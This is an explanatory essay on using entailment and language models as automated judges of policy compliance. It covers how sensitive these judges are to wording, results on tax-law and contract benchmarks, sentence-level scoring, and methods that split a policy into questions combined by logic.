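| supports | 22.6 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

F1 varied by 12 to 26 points between the best and worst verbs, depending on the model. "Contains" was the best verb for RoBERTa and the worst for BART. For mDeBERTa, a multilingual model, replacing "contains" with "has" cut F1 by more than half, although the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

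BART also did much better with "questions" than with "contains", even though a text that questions hate speech usually isn't hate speech. This may be partly because the labels competed with each other and every hypothesis had the same verb, so the right label could still score highest when the verb was unsuitable. A judge that tests one rule at a time has no competing labels, so an unsuitable verb could more easily lead it to the wrong verdict.

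Goldzycher and Schneider had found that "contains" worked best for the BART model. Different texts and labels were enough to make it the worst verb. So a wording that works well for a company's existing rules may not be the right choice for its next rule, even with the same model.

### Two wordings of the dose rule

For the rule against stating a dose, a developer might write "The reply states a drug dose" or "The reply contains a drug dose", which most people would treat as the same statement. The entailment probabilities below are invented, but differences of this size between the wordings are plausible given these studies.

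| Reply | "states a drug dose" | "contains a drug dose" |
|---|---|---|
| Most adults take 20 mg once a day. | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Your pharmacist can tell you the right dose of this drug. | 0.22 | 0.58 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies both replies correctly with the first wording and both incorrectly with the second. No threshold would classify both correctly with the second wording, because the model then scores the harmless reply higher than the violation.

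Scores can differ between wordings for good reason. "The reply tells the user how much to take" is close to the other paraphrases, but "Most adults take 20 mg" strictly tells the user only what other people take. A low score would be defensible, as it was for the restaurant booking. The rule as written doesn't settle whether it covers general information about doses or only instructions to the user, so the developer has to decide.

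Testing several paraphrases of a rule on the same unlabeled replies can reveal some of the model's errors, as can testing affirmative and negative versions of a statement. Paraphrases sometimes also reveal an ambiguity in the rule. They don't reveal errors the model makes with every wording, such as flagging a reply that quotes a dangerous dose from a forum to warn the user against it. Somebody has to label replies for the new rule to find those errors, including some replies that look like violations but aren't.

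## What happens when the rule is a long policy document?

The tests so far gave a model one short statement at a time, but a company's policy is usually a document. The rule against stating a drug dose might be in one section, the definition of "prescription drug" in another, and the exception for prescribed drugs in a third. To judge a reply, a model has to find the relevant parts and combine them.

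Most of the evidence on how well models do this comes from law, including tax statutes, contracts and privacy policies.

### How policy text differs from benchmark text

SNLI's premises average 14 tokens. The 607 non-disclosure agreements in *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) average 2,254, about 160 times as long, and such agreements are short compared with other contracts. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once, and 86 percent of the agreements exceed that.

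Legal text also depends on other legal text. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, counted how often this happens in nine sections of the US tax code, which average 489 words each. Among their subsections, 34 cite a different section by number, and 44 rely on one without citing it, for example by using "taxable income", which a different section defines. They also counted 50 subsections that contain an exception or a substitution, 55 that require arithmetic, and 62 that refer to time.

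A single sentence can combine several of these categories. For example, a sentence in one subsection replaces "$600" with "$750" in two other paragraphs for a person who is neither married nor a surviving spouse. A model given only this sentence cannot determine what the $750 is for.

AI policies contain fewer numbers, but their clauses can require just as much interpretation. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm while giving only general advice and admitting its lack of expertise. Suppose a user writes that their father has collapsed, and the chatbot explains how to do chest compressions. An entailment model judging the reply would have to combine several decisions into one score: whether the danger is real or part of a story the user is writing, whether it is imminent, whether instructions for chest compressions are general advice, and whether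 the reply admitted a lack of expertise clearly enough. If the instructions are too specific, the score would also have to reflect whether the duty to prevent harm outweighs the limit on advice, which may depend on a different part of the document.

### Tax law as a test

Holzenberger and colleagues turned the nine tax sections into a dataset called SARA, with 376 short cases. They simplified the text so that the sections refer only to one another. For each subsection, they wrote one case where it applies and one where it does not, and a law professor checked that the cases were coherent and plausible. This gave 276 yes-or-no cases. In the other 100, the task is to calculate how much tax somebody owes.

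Under one subsection, a person legally separated from a spouse under a decree of divorce doesn't count as married. In one case, Alice and Bob marry in 2012 and separate under such a decree in 2017. The hypothesis that the subsection applies to Alice for 2012 is false, because the decree came five years later. The case mentions everything the subsection requires, so a model has to compare the dates to get the answer right.

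The researchers gave BERT the relevant subsection, the case and the question. They also tried simpler networks and a version of BERT with further training on court opinions. On the 100 yes-or-no test cases, where guessing would score 50 percent, every model scored between 47 and 55 percent, and the best score came from a version of BERT that was not given the statute.

Length can't explain these results, because the models received only one subsection at a time. Missing text may explain some of them, since many subsections depend on others that the models didn't receive. The models were also trained on only 176 examples, with at most the top layer of BERT updated. The same method reached 73.6 percent on ordinary entailment data, so the method itself can work. But BERT had no general entailment training before it was trained on the tax cases, so the result is weaker evidence about ready-made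 entailment models than it seems.

A logic program solves all 376 cases. The researchers translated each subsection by hand into a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, and each case into facts, such as who married whom and when. The answers therefore follow from the text, and ambiguity in the law can't explain a model's wrong answers. But people read the law and the cases for the program, and a policy judge has to do that reading itself.

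*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested the language model GPT-3 on the same cases. With the statute in the prompt and no worked examples, GPT-3 got 71 percent right, compared with 59 percent for the best system based on BERT. Without the statute, it got 38 percent, so it did use the text, at least with this prompt. With ten worked examples in the prompt, it got 57 percent whether or not the statute was included.

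Some of the errors came from mishandling the statute's structure. In one case, GPT-3 correctly identified Alice as Bob's stepmother but then applied the paragraph for parents and their ancestors instead of the one for stepparents directly below it. When the prompt omitted the statute, GPT-3 sometimes cited an incorrect version from memory.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote short statutes with invented words so that GPT-3 couldn't answer from memory. In one, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and a parkinse is any "portle" or any "frestes". Alexis is a portle. GPT-3 restated all the definitions correctly but then wrongly concluded that the subsection on soultratesslies applied to Alexis. AI policies also define their own terms, and a judge has to follow those definitions even when a word is unfamiliar or has a different ordinary meaning.

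### Newer models and the question of memory

Language models from 2024 and 2025 get most of the yes-or-no tax cases right. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, put all the statutes in the prompt and let each model answer directly. Gemini 3 Pro got 94.85 percent right, and the older GPT-4o got 83.46 percent. The models differed much more on the cases that require an amount, where GPT-5.1 gave the exact figure 82.29 percent of the time and GPT-4o 10.42 percent.

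*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) reports similar results for calculating tax amounts. GPT-5 got 76 of 100 cases right to the nearest dollar. The best system got 87 right. It used GPT-4.1 to translate only the facts of each case, and a logic program with hand-written rules then calculated the amount.

SARA has been on the internet since 2020, so models may have seen it in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested this by asking models to pick the original wording of a case from among reworded versions. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5 percent and GPT-4o at least 24.5 percent. Models that recognized more of the text also tended to do better on the yes-or-no cases. Memorization may not explain this, because a model can recognize a text without remembering the answer, and the models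 that recognized the most were mostly also the newest.

The researchers therefore made new versions of the dataset. They changed the figures in the cases by up to 30 percent, changed the numbers in the statutes, or did both, then used the logic program to work out the new answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models that answered directly. The yes-or-no columns cover only cases that depend on numbers.

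| Model | Yes or no: original | Cases changed | Statutes changed | Both changed | Amounts: original | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 | 81 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 | 80 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 | 70 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 10 | 15 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that memorization substantially inflated the original scores. The yes-or-no results fit this conclusion, because scores did not drop for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the models that had recognized the least text.

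When only the statutes changed, GPT-5's score fell from 80 to 77. If it had been recalling tax amounts from memory, it should have failed nearly every case in which the new statutes changed the tax due, so it must have calculated most of its answers from the text in the prompt.

Something other than memory may therefore explain part of the drop in the yes-or-no cases. In the changed cases, the wrong amounts differ from the right ones by only 1 to 5 percent, so a small arithmetic error can reverse the answer. When only the statutes changed, all 12 models in the study scored between 80 and 85 percent, whether they had scored 80 or 99 before. The test items themselves could cause this shared limit, though the researchers checked the new statutes by hand. When models only translated the cases for the logic program, their scores fell little or not at all (Gemini 3 Pro stayed between 96 and 98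 percent), but the same program also produced the answer key.

Rewording the cases that don't depend on numbers made little difference. GPT-5 stayed at 90 percent and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 92 to 89 percent. These models seem much less sensitive to phrasing than the small entailment models that changed their verdicts when a single verb was changed. A policy team that uses one as a judge should probably worry less about phrasing than about whether the model detects that an age limit has gone from 16 to 18.

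### Models trained on general entailment data

These tax results don't cover the kind of entailment model a developer would download, one trained on SNLI or MNLI. COLIEE, a yearly competition on legal text, is a closer test. In one of its tasks, systems are given a statement from a Japanese bar exam question and the relevant articles of the civil code, and must decide whether the articles entail the statement.

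In 2023, a DeBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI answered 66.34 percent of the legal exam questions correctly. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) cites this result as evidence that models with over 90 percent accuracy on general benchmarks do much worse on legal text. The gap is larger than it looks, because the model had also trained on questions from earlier exams.

The model answered 67 of the 101 questions correctly (66.34 percent). It was right on 77.55 percent of the questions where the articles supported the statement, but on only 55.77 percent of those where they did not, which is little better than chance. The winning system, a general language model with no training on the task, got 78.22 percent.

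The questions show why "no" is hard. Under one article, the right to cancel an act ends if nobody uses it within five years after ratifying the act becomes possible. The exam statement repeats the article nearly word for word but counts the five years from the act itself, so the answer is no even though the word overlap suggests entailment. In another question, which DeBERTa got wrong, A sells a painting to C while B is looking after it, and the model has to match these people to the article's principal, agent and third party. A policy judge has to do the same kind of matching when the policy says "operator" and "user" but the record gives the names of a company and a person.

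Training on the right kind of example can help a lot. In an abstract reprinted by Illinois Lawyer Now (2023), Alice Kwak and colleagues describe a dataset about legal wills. Each item has a statement from a will, the relevant law, and the conditions at the time of the person's death. All eight entailment models they trained on it scored above 80 percent in both accuracy and macro F1. This format suits policy checks because it includes both the rule and the facts and keeps them separate. But these scores don't show how the models would do in other areas of law.

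Rabinia and Nygaard (2022), in *Compliance Checking with NLI*, applied models trained only on general entailment to privacy rules. They built small networks with a pre-BERT architecture. Their premise was the GDPR article that gives people the right to withdraw their consent at any time. The table shows the probabilities for sentences that a privacy policy might contain.

| Training data | Sentence | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
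|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | You have no right to withdraw your consent | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| MNLI, government texts | You have no right to withdraw your consent | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| MNLI, government texts | You cannot withdraw your consent any time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| MNLI, government texts | At any time you can withdraw your consent | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The model trained on government texts was much more confident, even though it was only 64 percent accurate on its own validation data, compared with 81 percent for the SNLI model. Rabinia and Nygaard take this to mean that training on text closer to the law matters more than a high benchmark score.

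That is plausible, but these examples can't establish it. Both sentences with near-certain verdicts contain a negation, and a model that had only learned to associate negation with contradiction would have done just as well. The sentence without a negation nearly repeats the premise, yet the model gave contradiction a probability of 0.29. The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, had no labeled privacy policies to measure accuracy on, and call the work preliminary.

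### Reading a whole contract

In the ContractNLI dataset, the premise is an entire contract. For each contract, annotators labeled the same 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination", as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned. They also marked the sentences or list items that justify the label, so that a lawyer can check a model's answer against the text.

Since most of the contracts are too long for BERT, Koreeda and Manning cut each one into overlapping windows. The model reads the hypothesis with one window at a time. For each window, it gives probabilities for the three labels and estimates how likely each passage is to be evidence. The software then averages the label probabilities over the windows, giving more weight to those that seem to contain evidence:

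$$\hat{y}_E = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, \hat{y}_{E,m}}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Here $\hat{y}_{E,m}$ is the entailment probability from window $m$, and $w_m$ is the average evidence probability of its passages. In an invented example, one window has an entailment probability of 0.90 and a weight of 0.20, and another has a probability of 0.30 and a weight of 0.02. A plain average would be 0.60, but the weighted average is 0.85 because the second window has a tenth of the first one's weight.

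| Method | Accuracy | F1, entailment | F1, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each hypothesis | 0.674 | 0.428 | 0.083 |
| Word counts over the whole contract | 0.733 | 0.641 | 0.197 |
| BERT, large | 0.875 | 0.834 | 0.357 |
| DeBERTa, trained first on finding contract clauses | 0.892 | 0.859 | 0.405 |

Accuracy is 0.892, but the F1 for contradictions is less than half of that for entailment. A policy team using this method to find conflicts between a document and its rules would be looking for contradictions. Koreeda and Manning attribute the low score to the small number of contradictions in the data. Only around half of the hypotheses have examples of both entailment and contradiction, so the model had few contradictions to learn from, and a few contracts can change the score a lot.

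The models were better at locating the relevant passage. When the researchers set the threshold so that the last model in the table found 80 percent of the evidence, more than 80 percent of the passages it picked were correct. Finding the clause seems to have been easier than working out that it contradicts the hypothesis. Koreeda and Manning say one source of difficulty is that contracts often negate something by listing it as an exception.

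The 17 hypotheses are also the same in training and testing, so a model could learn what a survival clause usually looks like without reading the hypothesis closely, much as 17 separate classifiers would. The results therefore apply to a company that checks many documents against the same few rules for years, but they provide little evidence of how well a model would handle a new rule.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

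People who check whether a document supports everything in its summary have had the length problem too. Their task is close to checking the rule that a chatbot's answer must be supported by the documents supplied with the question. Entailment fits that rule better than any other, but early attempts to use it failed. One ready-made entailment model was right 52 percent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

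In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced much of the failure to the length of the input. Entailment models learn from pairs of sentences, but the early attempts gave them whole documents. In one example, the document doesn't support the last sentence of a three-sentence summary, yet an entailment model that read the full document and summary together gave entailment a probability of 0.91.

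Their method splits both texts into sentences and scores every possible pair. For the same example, the entailment probabilities were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
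| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The software keeps the highest score in each column, which is the best support that any document sentence gives to that summary sentence. It then averages these:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij} = \frac{0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04}{3} = 0.67$$

$E_{ij}$ is the probability that document sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and $N$ is the number of summary sentences. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985. The table also identifies the unsupported sentence, which a single score for the whole text cannot do.

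The average can hide an error in a longer text. If nine sentences of an answer score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89. A developer who wants every claim to be supported should use the lowest column score instead of the average.

Taking the highest score in each column also means that one mistaken high score is enough to make a false claim look supported. Suppose that each irrelevant sentence has a 1 percent chance of getting such a score, and that the errors are independent. In a document of 200 irrelevant sentences, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 percent. Laban and colleagues reduced this sensitivity to single errors with a second version of the method, which sorts the scores in each column into 50 ranges, counts how many fall into each, and uses a small trained layer to turn the counts into one score.

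The second version reached 74.4 percent balanced accuracy on six datasets of summaries that people had checked for errors, 5 points above earlier work. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones, used here because the share of consistent summaries ranges from 7 to 91 percent across the datasets. A score of 74.4 percent still means about one error in four, on the task that suits entailment models best. Entailment models have improved since 2021, so a current one would probably do better with the same procedure.

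### Where sentence pairs fail for policies

Scoring sentence pairs works when a single sentence of the document is enough to support a claim, but policies often spread a requirement over several sentences. For example, a policy's definitions might include "Dosage figures count as medical advice," and a rule ten pages later might be "The assistant must not give medical advice." Only together do these entail that the assistant must not state a dose. Every score for that claim could therefore be low, and the judge would then classify the claim as not addressed by the policy.

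An exception causes the opposite error. If the policy adds, "This restriction does not apply to operators of licensed pharmacies," a pharmacy's chatbot may give medical advice. But the prohibition still contradicts "The pharmacy's chatbot may give medical advice", probably with a high score. The exception by itself is close to neutral because it doesn't identify the restriction. A method that keeps only the highest contradiction score would therefore flag the chatbot for something the policy allows. Summary checks don't have this problem because more text can only add support, whereas a later sentence in a policy can cancel an earlier one.

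Developers can fix some of these problems before the model runs by writing definitions into the clauses that use them and keeping each exception in the same passage as its rule. Larger windows also help, up to the length the model handles well. All of these measures add work whenever the policy changes.

Checking every claim in a reply against every sentence in a long policy can be slow. A policy of 200 sentences and a reply with five claims make 1,000 pairs, which CrossingGuard's large model would take almost three seconds to check. Comparing each claim only with the policy sentences that resemble it most would reduce the number of pairs.

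Brackin's results suggest that this is risky. The study looked for privacy policies that contradict themselves, for example by promising not to sell personal information in one section and describing disclosures to advertising partners in another. Language models extracted the statements, and filters then removed some pairs, partly based on how similar the two statements were. An entailment model screened the remaining pairs, and three language models made the final decision by majority vote.

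In a later run, Brackin also sent the panel pairs that the similarity filter would have removed. The share of the 123 companies with at least one contradiction rose from 13.0 to 20.3 percent. The panel confirmed contradictions among the dissimilar pairs at a rate of the same order as among the similar ones. Nobody checked the panel's verdicts against those of experts, so some of these contradictions may not be real. If the panel was even roughly right, a filter based on similarity discards many of the conflicts it should keep.

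Brackin used the entailment model only as a screen because its accuracy on legal text seemed too low for a final decision. Many of the conflicts in the study also aren't strict contradictions. For example, a company's promise not to sell data can be true even if the company discloses that data to advertisers. The promise is still misleading, but a strict entailment model would correctly label the two statements neutral.

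### From tax cases to chatbot replies

The legal tests are easier than policy checks in several ways. SARA's cases average four sentences and state nearly every fact the answer depends on. The question also names the subsection to apply, while a policy judge must work out which rules apply. The answer is yes in exactly half of the yes-or-no test cases, but most chatbot replies break no rule, so a judge with the same error rates would raise many more false alarms for each real violation.

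In other ways, SARA's tax statutes are harder to apply than most AI policies. They require calculations that few AI policies do, such as the tax on income between $22,100 and $53,500, and arithmetic caused many of the errors on SARA. The sections also nest their provisions up to six levels deep. A language model that fails on tax amounts might do well on a policy written in plain English, at least where the policy's terms are clear.

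The safest conclusion to carry over from these legal tests is that a good score on ordinary entailment data doesn't show that a model can apply definitions, exceptions and conditions. DeBERTa's results on the bar exam are direct evidence of this, since the five-year question would be no easier if it were about a chatbot. The size of the error rates doesn't carry over. We can't predict accuracy on a company's rules about medical advice from the 66 percent accuracy on Japanese civil law or from Gemini 3 Pro's 95 percent on tax law.

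SARA's design is easier to apply to AI policies than its results are. For each clause of a policy, a developer can write two cases that differ as little as possible, one where the clause applies and one where it doesn't. For the dose rule's exception, the user might say "My doctor prescribed this last week" in one case and "My doctor might prescribe this next week" in the other. A judge that applies the clause correctly should allow the dose only in the first case, while one that just looks for the words "doctor" and "prescribe" will give both cases the same verdict.

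## Does splitting a policy into small questions help?

A developer can break a policy into short questions about the case, have a model answer each one separately, and use ordinary code to combine the answers into a verdict. This extends the method of rewriting a rule as factual statements to policies with many conditions. The logic program that solved every SARA tax case also combined small facts, but people had supplied the rules and the facts. Here a model supplies the facts, so the method works only if the model's answers are accurate enough and the questions capture what the policy requires.

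### One model, two ways of asking

Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos (2021), in *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering*, compared this method with ordinary entailment. They paired government policies, such as the rules for claiming housing benefit, with scenarios describing a person's situation. The correct label is "yes" if the scenario satisfies the policy, "no" if it doesn't, and "not enough information" if it leaves out a fact needed to decide.

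Both methods used the encoder RoBERTa. In the first, RoBERTa took the policy as the premise and the scenario as the hypothesis, as in framing (b), and output a single label. In the second, it took the scenario and one question as input, separately for each condition, and a hand-written logical expression combined the answers into a label. The test set, QA4PC, has 133 policies, none of which are in the training data, and 1,099 scenarios. The table shows macro accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the three labels, so guessing would score 0.33.

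| Training data | Whole policy as an entailment pair | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Other government policies | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| General data only | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Trained only on general data, the entailment model was barely better than guessing. But the models in the second row differ in training data as well as method. The entailment model trained on SNLI's photo captions, while the question-answering model trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text. BoolQ is much closer to the task, which probably explains part of the gap. The first row is a fairer comparison because both models trained on the same conversations about government policies, but a heuristic assigned the training labels, which the researchers describe as noisy.

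The entailment format was also harder for people. Two volunteers judged 50 scenarios both ways. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.38 when they gave one label for the whole policy and 0.70 when they answered the separate questions and the expression was used to compute the label. Answering all the questions was also faster, taking 27 seconds per scenario compared with 39. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of the entailment model's difficulty came from the task.

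The main limit of the comparison is that experts had already done much of the work of interpreting the policies. Two of the researchers wrote the questions and expressions, averaging 113 seconds per expression, and the third checked 50 and disagreed with 4. The policies are also short, with an average of 2.3 questions each, so the study provides little evidence about documents with hundreds of rules. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and a current language model would probably do much better with the whole policy, leaving less room for splitting to improve the results.

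### Combining the answers

Suppose the dose rule, which already has an exception for prescribed drugs, also has one for chatbots operated by licensed pharmacies. The chatbot again tells a user that most adults take 20 mg once a day. It is clear from the record that the drug needs a prescription, but not who operates the chatbot.

| | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| $Q_1$ | Does the reply state a dose? | Yes |
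| $Q_2$ | Is the drug a prescription drug? | Yes |
| $Q_3$ | Does the user say that a clinician prescribed it? | No |
| $Q_4$ | Does a licensed pharmacy operate the chatbot? | Not enough information |

The reply breaks the rule if the first two answers are yes and neither exception applies. With $\land$ for AND, $\lor$ for OR and $\neg$ for NOT:

$$\text{violation} = Q_1 \land Q_2 \land \neg(Q_3 \lor Q_4)$$

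An AND is "no" as soon as one of its parts is "no", whatever the other parts are. An OR is "yes" as soon as one part is "yes". Otherwise, a missing answer leaves the result unknown:

| First answer | Second answer | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not enough information | Not enough information | Yes |
| No | Not enough information | No | Not enough information |
| Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information |

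NOT swaps "yes" and "no" and leaves "not enough information" unchanged.

In the example, $Q_3 \lor Q_4$ combines a "no" with a missing answer, so the result is unknown, and it stays unknown after the NOT. The final AND joins two yeses with this unknown, which gives "not enough information". The developer can see that only $Q_4$ is missing and look up who operates the chatbot. A single "neutral" label for the whole policy would not show which answer was missing. If the user had mentioned a prescription, the OR would be "yes" and the reply would comply, whoever operated the chatbot.

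The operators can be too cautious because they work on one pair of answers at a time. If a user's age is unknown, they return "not enough information" for "the user is under 18 or the user is not under 18", although that statement is true of everybody. A logic solver, a program that reasons about all the formulas together, avoids this mistake.

### How errors combine

Suppose that a violation requires five conditions to hold, and that a model judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all five answers are right is

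$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

The verdict can still be right when some answers are wrong. If only four of the five conditions hold, the correct verdict is "no violation". The model wrongly reports a violation only if it answers yes to the false condition and gets the other four right.

| Conditions that really hold | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| All five | $0.95^5$ = 77 percent |
| Four | $1 - 0.05 \times 0.95^4$ = 96 percent |
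| Three | $1 - 0.05^2 \times 0.95^3$ = 99.8 percent |

This judge would miss almost a quarter of violations but rarely flag a compliant reply. With five separate prohibitions joined by OR, it would rarely miss a violation but would flag 23 percent of compliant replies, because a reply that breaks none of the prohibitions passes only if all five answers are right. The model would need about 99 percent accuracy on each question to get all five right 95 percent of the time.

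In QA4PC, RoBERTa's macro accuracy was 0.68 on the individual questions and 0.69 on the final labels. The test set has about three questions per scenario, so if every answer had to be right and the errors were independent, only about 31 percent of the final labels would be correct. Evidently, many wrong answers did not change the final label.

But real errors are not independent. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) ran a small language model 100 times on each of several messages, using a moderation policy split into clauses. For a given message, the model usually judged a clause correctly every time or wrongly every time. It also misread certain clauses, such as the one about gender, across many messages. Rewording a clause might fix such errors, but repeating the question would not.

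The judge got at least one policy clause wrong for most messages, but these errors often didn't change the verdict. The policy covers messages that target a group by ethnicity, gender, nationality or several other characteristics, so a wrong "yes" for gender doesn't affect the verdict if the message actually targets a nationality. The explanation would still be wrong, which matters if a developer uses the answers to see why the judge flagged a message.

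### Automatic translation of policies

Newer systems also use language models to write the questions and formulas. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) does this for contract review. A language model turns each guideline in a company's playbook into a logical formula and writes a true-or-false question for every fact in the formula. One guideline, about overly broad confidentiality clauses, becomes five questions, including whether the clause covers spoken information and whether that information needs written confirmation. Before using a rule, the system tests it on a passage written to violate it. If the rule misses the violation, a language model repairs it.

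The test applied 95 guidelines to five real non-disclosure agreements, and the company's legal team verified the 475 resulting decisions. When GPT-4.1 answered the questions, F1 on violations was 73.7 percent. With four prompts that gave GPT-4.1 the full guideline and contract, F1 was between 42.2 and 42.9 percent, mainly because the model flagged too many compliant cases. Accuracy with these prompts was 73 to 76 percent, lower than the 86.5 percent from labeling every case compliant.

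Splitting doesn't account for the whole improvement. PolicyGuard also rewrites each guideline as a more precise rule, and adding the rewritten rule to an ordinary prompt raised accuracy from 76.1 to 84.4 percent. The full system reached 93.4 percent, so more precise wording produced almost half of the gain. A team that keeps a single-prompt judge could get this part of the gain by wording its policy more precisely. The full system was also more consistent, giving the same verdict in all ten repeated runs for 97 percent of the decisions. All the guidelines came from one company, and the documents are confidential, so others can't repeat the test.

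Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a system that translates both the policy and the text under review into logic. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. It checks what a chatbot says about a policy, for example that a customer qualifies for a refund, and not whether the chatbot itself followed a rule. Language models first turn the policy into formal rules, which people can review. For each answer, three language models then translate the facts and the claim, and a solver tests whether the claim follows:

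$$M \land P \models C$$

Here $M$ is the set of policy rules, $P$ the facts of the case, $C$ the claim, and $\models$ means "entails". The solver's main results are valid, invalid and satisfiable, which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral in the strict logical sense. By default, the system gives a definite result only if all three translations agree.

In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park, and the chatbot says no. The policy lets visitors buy credits at a discount, which lowers the cost to just under $35.34. The solver found that the chatbot's answer didn't follow from the policy, while two language models, one of them in reasoning mode, accepted it.

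The 2025 version had a soundness of 99.2 percent, meaning that 0.8 percent of all its decisions were wrong approvals. Its recall, the share of correct answers it approved, was 15.6 percent. An, Bayless and colleagues tested a 2026 version three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs. They made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by deleting a condition. No human reviewed the rules. The table shows percentages, except for the counts of approvals.

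| Judge | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS system, three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 14.9 |
| AWS system, one translation | 344 | 27 | 98.4 | 92.2 | 28.0 |
| Three language model judges agree | 396 | 30 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 32.4 |
| One language model, extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 55.0 |

Soundness makes the AWS system look more reliable than it is, because a judge that never approved anything would score 100 percent. About one in 18 of the AWS system's approvals was wrong, compared with one in 14 for the single language model with extended thinking, which approved almost four times as many answers. Most of the AWS system's lead in soundness therefore comes from approving fewer answers. An and colleagues defend this trade-off for regulated industries, where they argue that a wrong approval does more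 harm than a rejection. A rejected answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision. But a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is too slow for many live conversations.

Logitext, a system by Oh and colleagues, automates less, because somebody must first mark the policy's clauses and the logical links between them. A language model judges the clauses and a solver combines them. On five moderation policies with 6 to 22 clauses, Logitext was more accurate overall than an ordinary prompt with examples, but the test had only 12 messages per policy.

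A larger test used 100 cases for each of five legal tasks. Logitext's accuracy was 1 to 11 points higher on four of them but 39 points lower on the fifth (0.33 against 0.72), so its average was slightly lower, 0.59 against 0.61. Some of its errors came from misjudging a clause in cases the model had answered correctly by reading the whole text at once.

### Weaker models gain more

The benefit of splitting depends on the model that answers the questions. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested this on four policy tasks, including whether a support agent escalated a complaint at the right time. Strong language models write the questions and the code that combines the answers, then revise both when they find cases the program gets wrong. A cheaper model answers the questions without reasoning first.

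With the small model GPT-5.4-nano, this method scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on the four tasks. The same model scored 0.38 to 0.60 when given the whole policy and 0.56 to 0.69 with the best automatically improved prompts. Switching from the weakest to the strongest of three models raised scores by an average of 0.26 with improved prompts, but only 0.09 with the questions. For one task, the search for good questions with the strongest model ended with a single question, so splitting added nothing there.

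PolicyGuard's results are consistent with this. On a subset of 40 guidelines, it scored an F1 of 70.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a document-review tool, scored 65.4 percent with the stronger Opus 4.6 and the raw guidelines. PolicyGuard's 5.4-point lead here is much smaller than its lead over prompts for GPT-4.1. Splitting is therefore most promising for cheap judges, which makes it relevant to entailment models.

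### Mistakes in the questions and formulas

If a question or formula misstates the policy, even correct answers can lead to wrong verdicts. Malik and colleagues describe a question that asked whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", although the guideline didn't say when it had to be marked. For another rule, the model answered every question correctly, but the formula combined the answers in a way that flagged acceptable clauses. Logitext lost accuracy on some tasks because the annotation treated a list of examples as a list of requirements.

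Exceptions cause trouble here too. An airline's refund policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, including for passengers denied boarding. The AWS system turned the restriction and its exceptions into two contradictory rules. After several person-hours of review, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 among 62 test statements, and recall rose from 25.0 to 45.5 percent. These figures are probably optimistic, because the reviewers held out only about a third of the tests.

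When a policy is split into questions, a missing question is harder to notice than a wrong one. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that checks an AI agent's actions against questions compiled from a policy. Of 101 incorrect actions in a labeled sample, 42 failed none of the questions. The questions covered the policy but not the user's request, so an agent could follow every rule and still change the wrong booking. The language model that compiled the questions also needed an explicit instruction that a condition is not ruled out just because nobody has discussed it. Without that instruction, a phone company's check on whether the agent had enabled roaming could pass because the user was "not traveling", even though nobody had asked whether they were.

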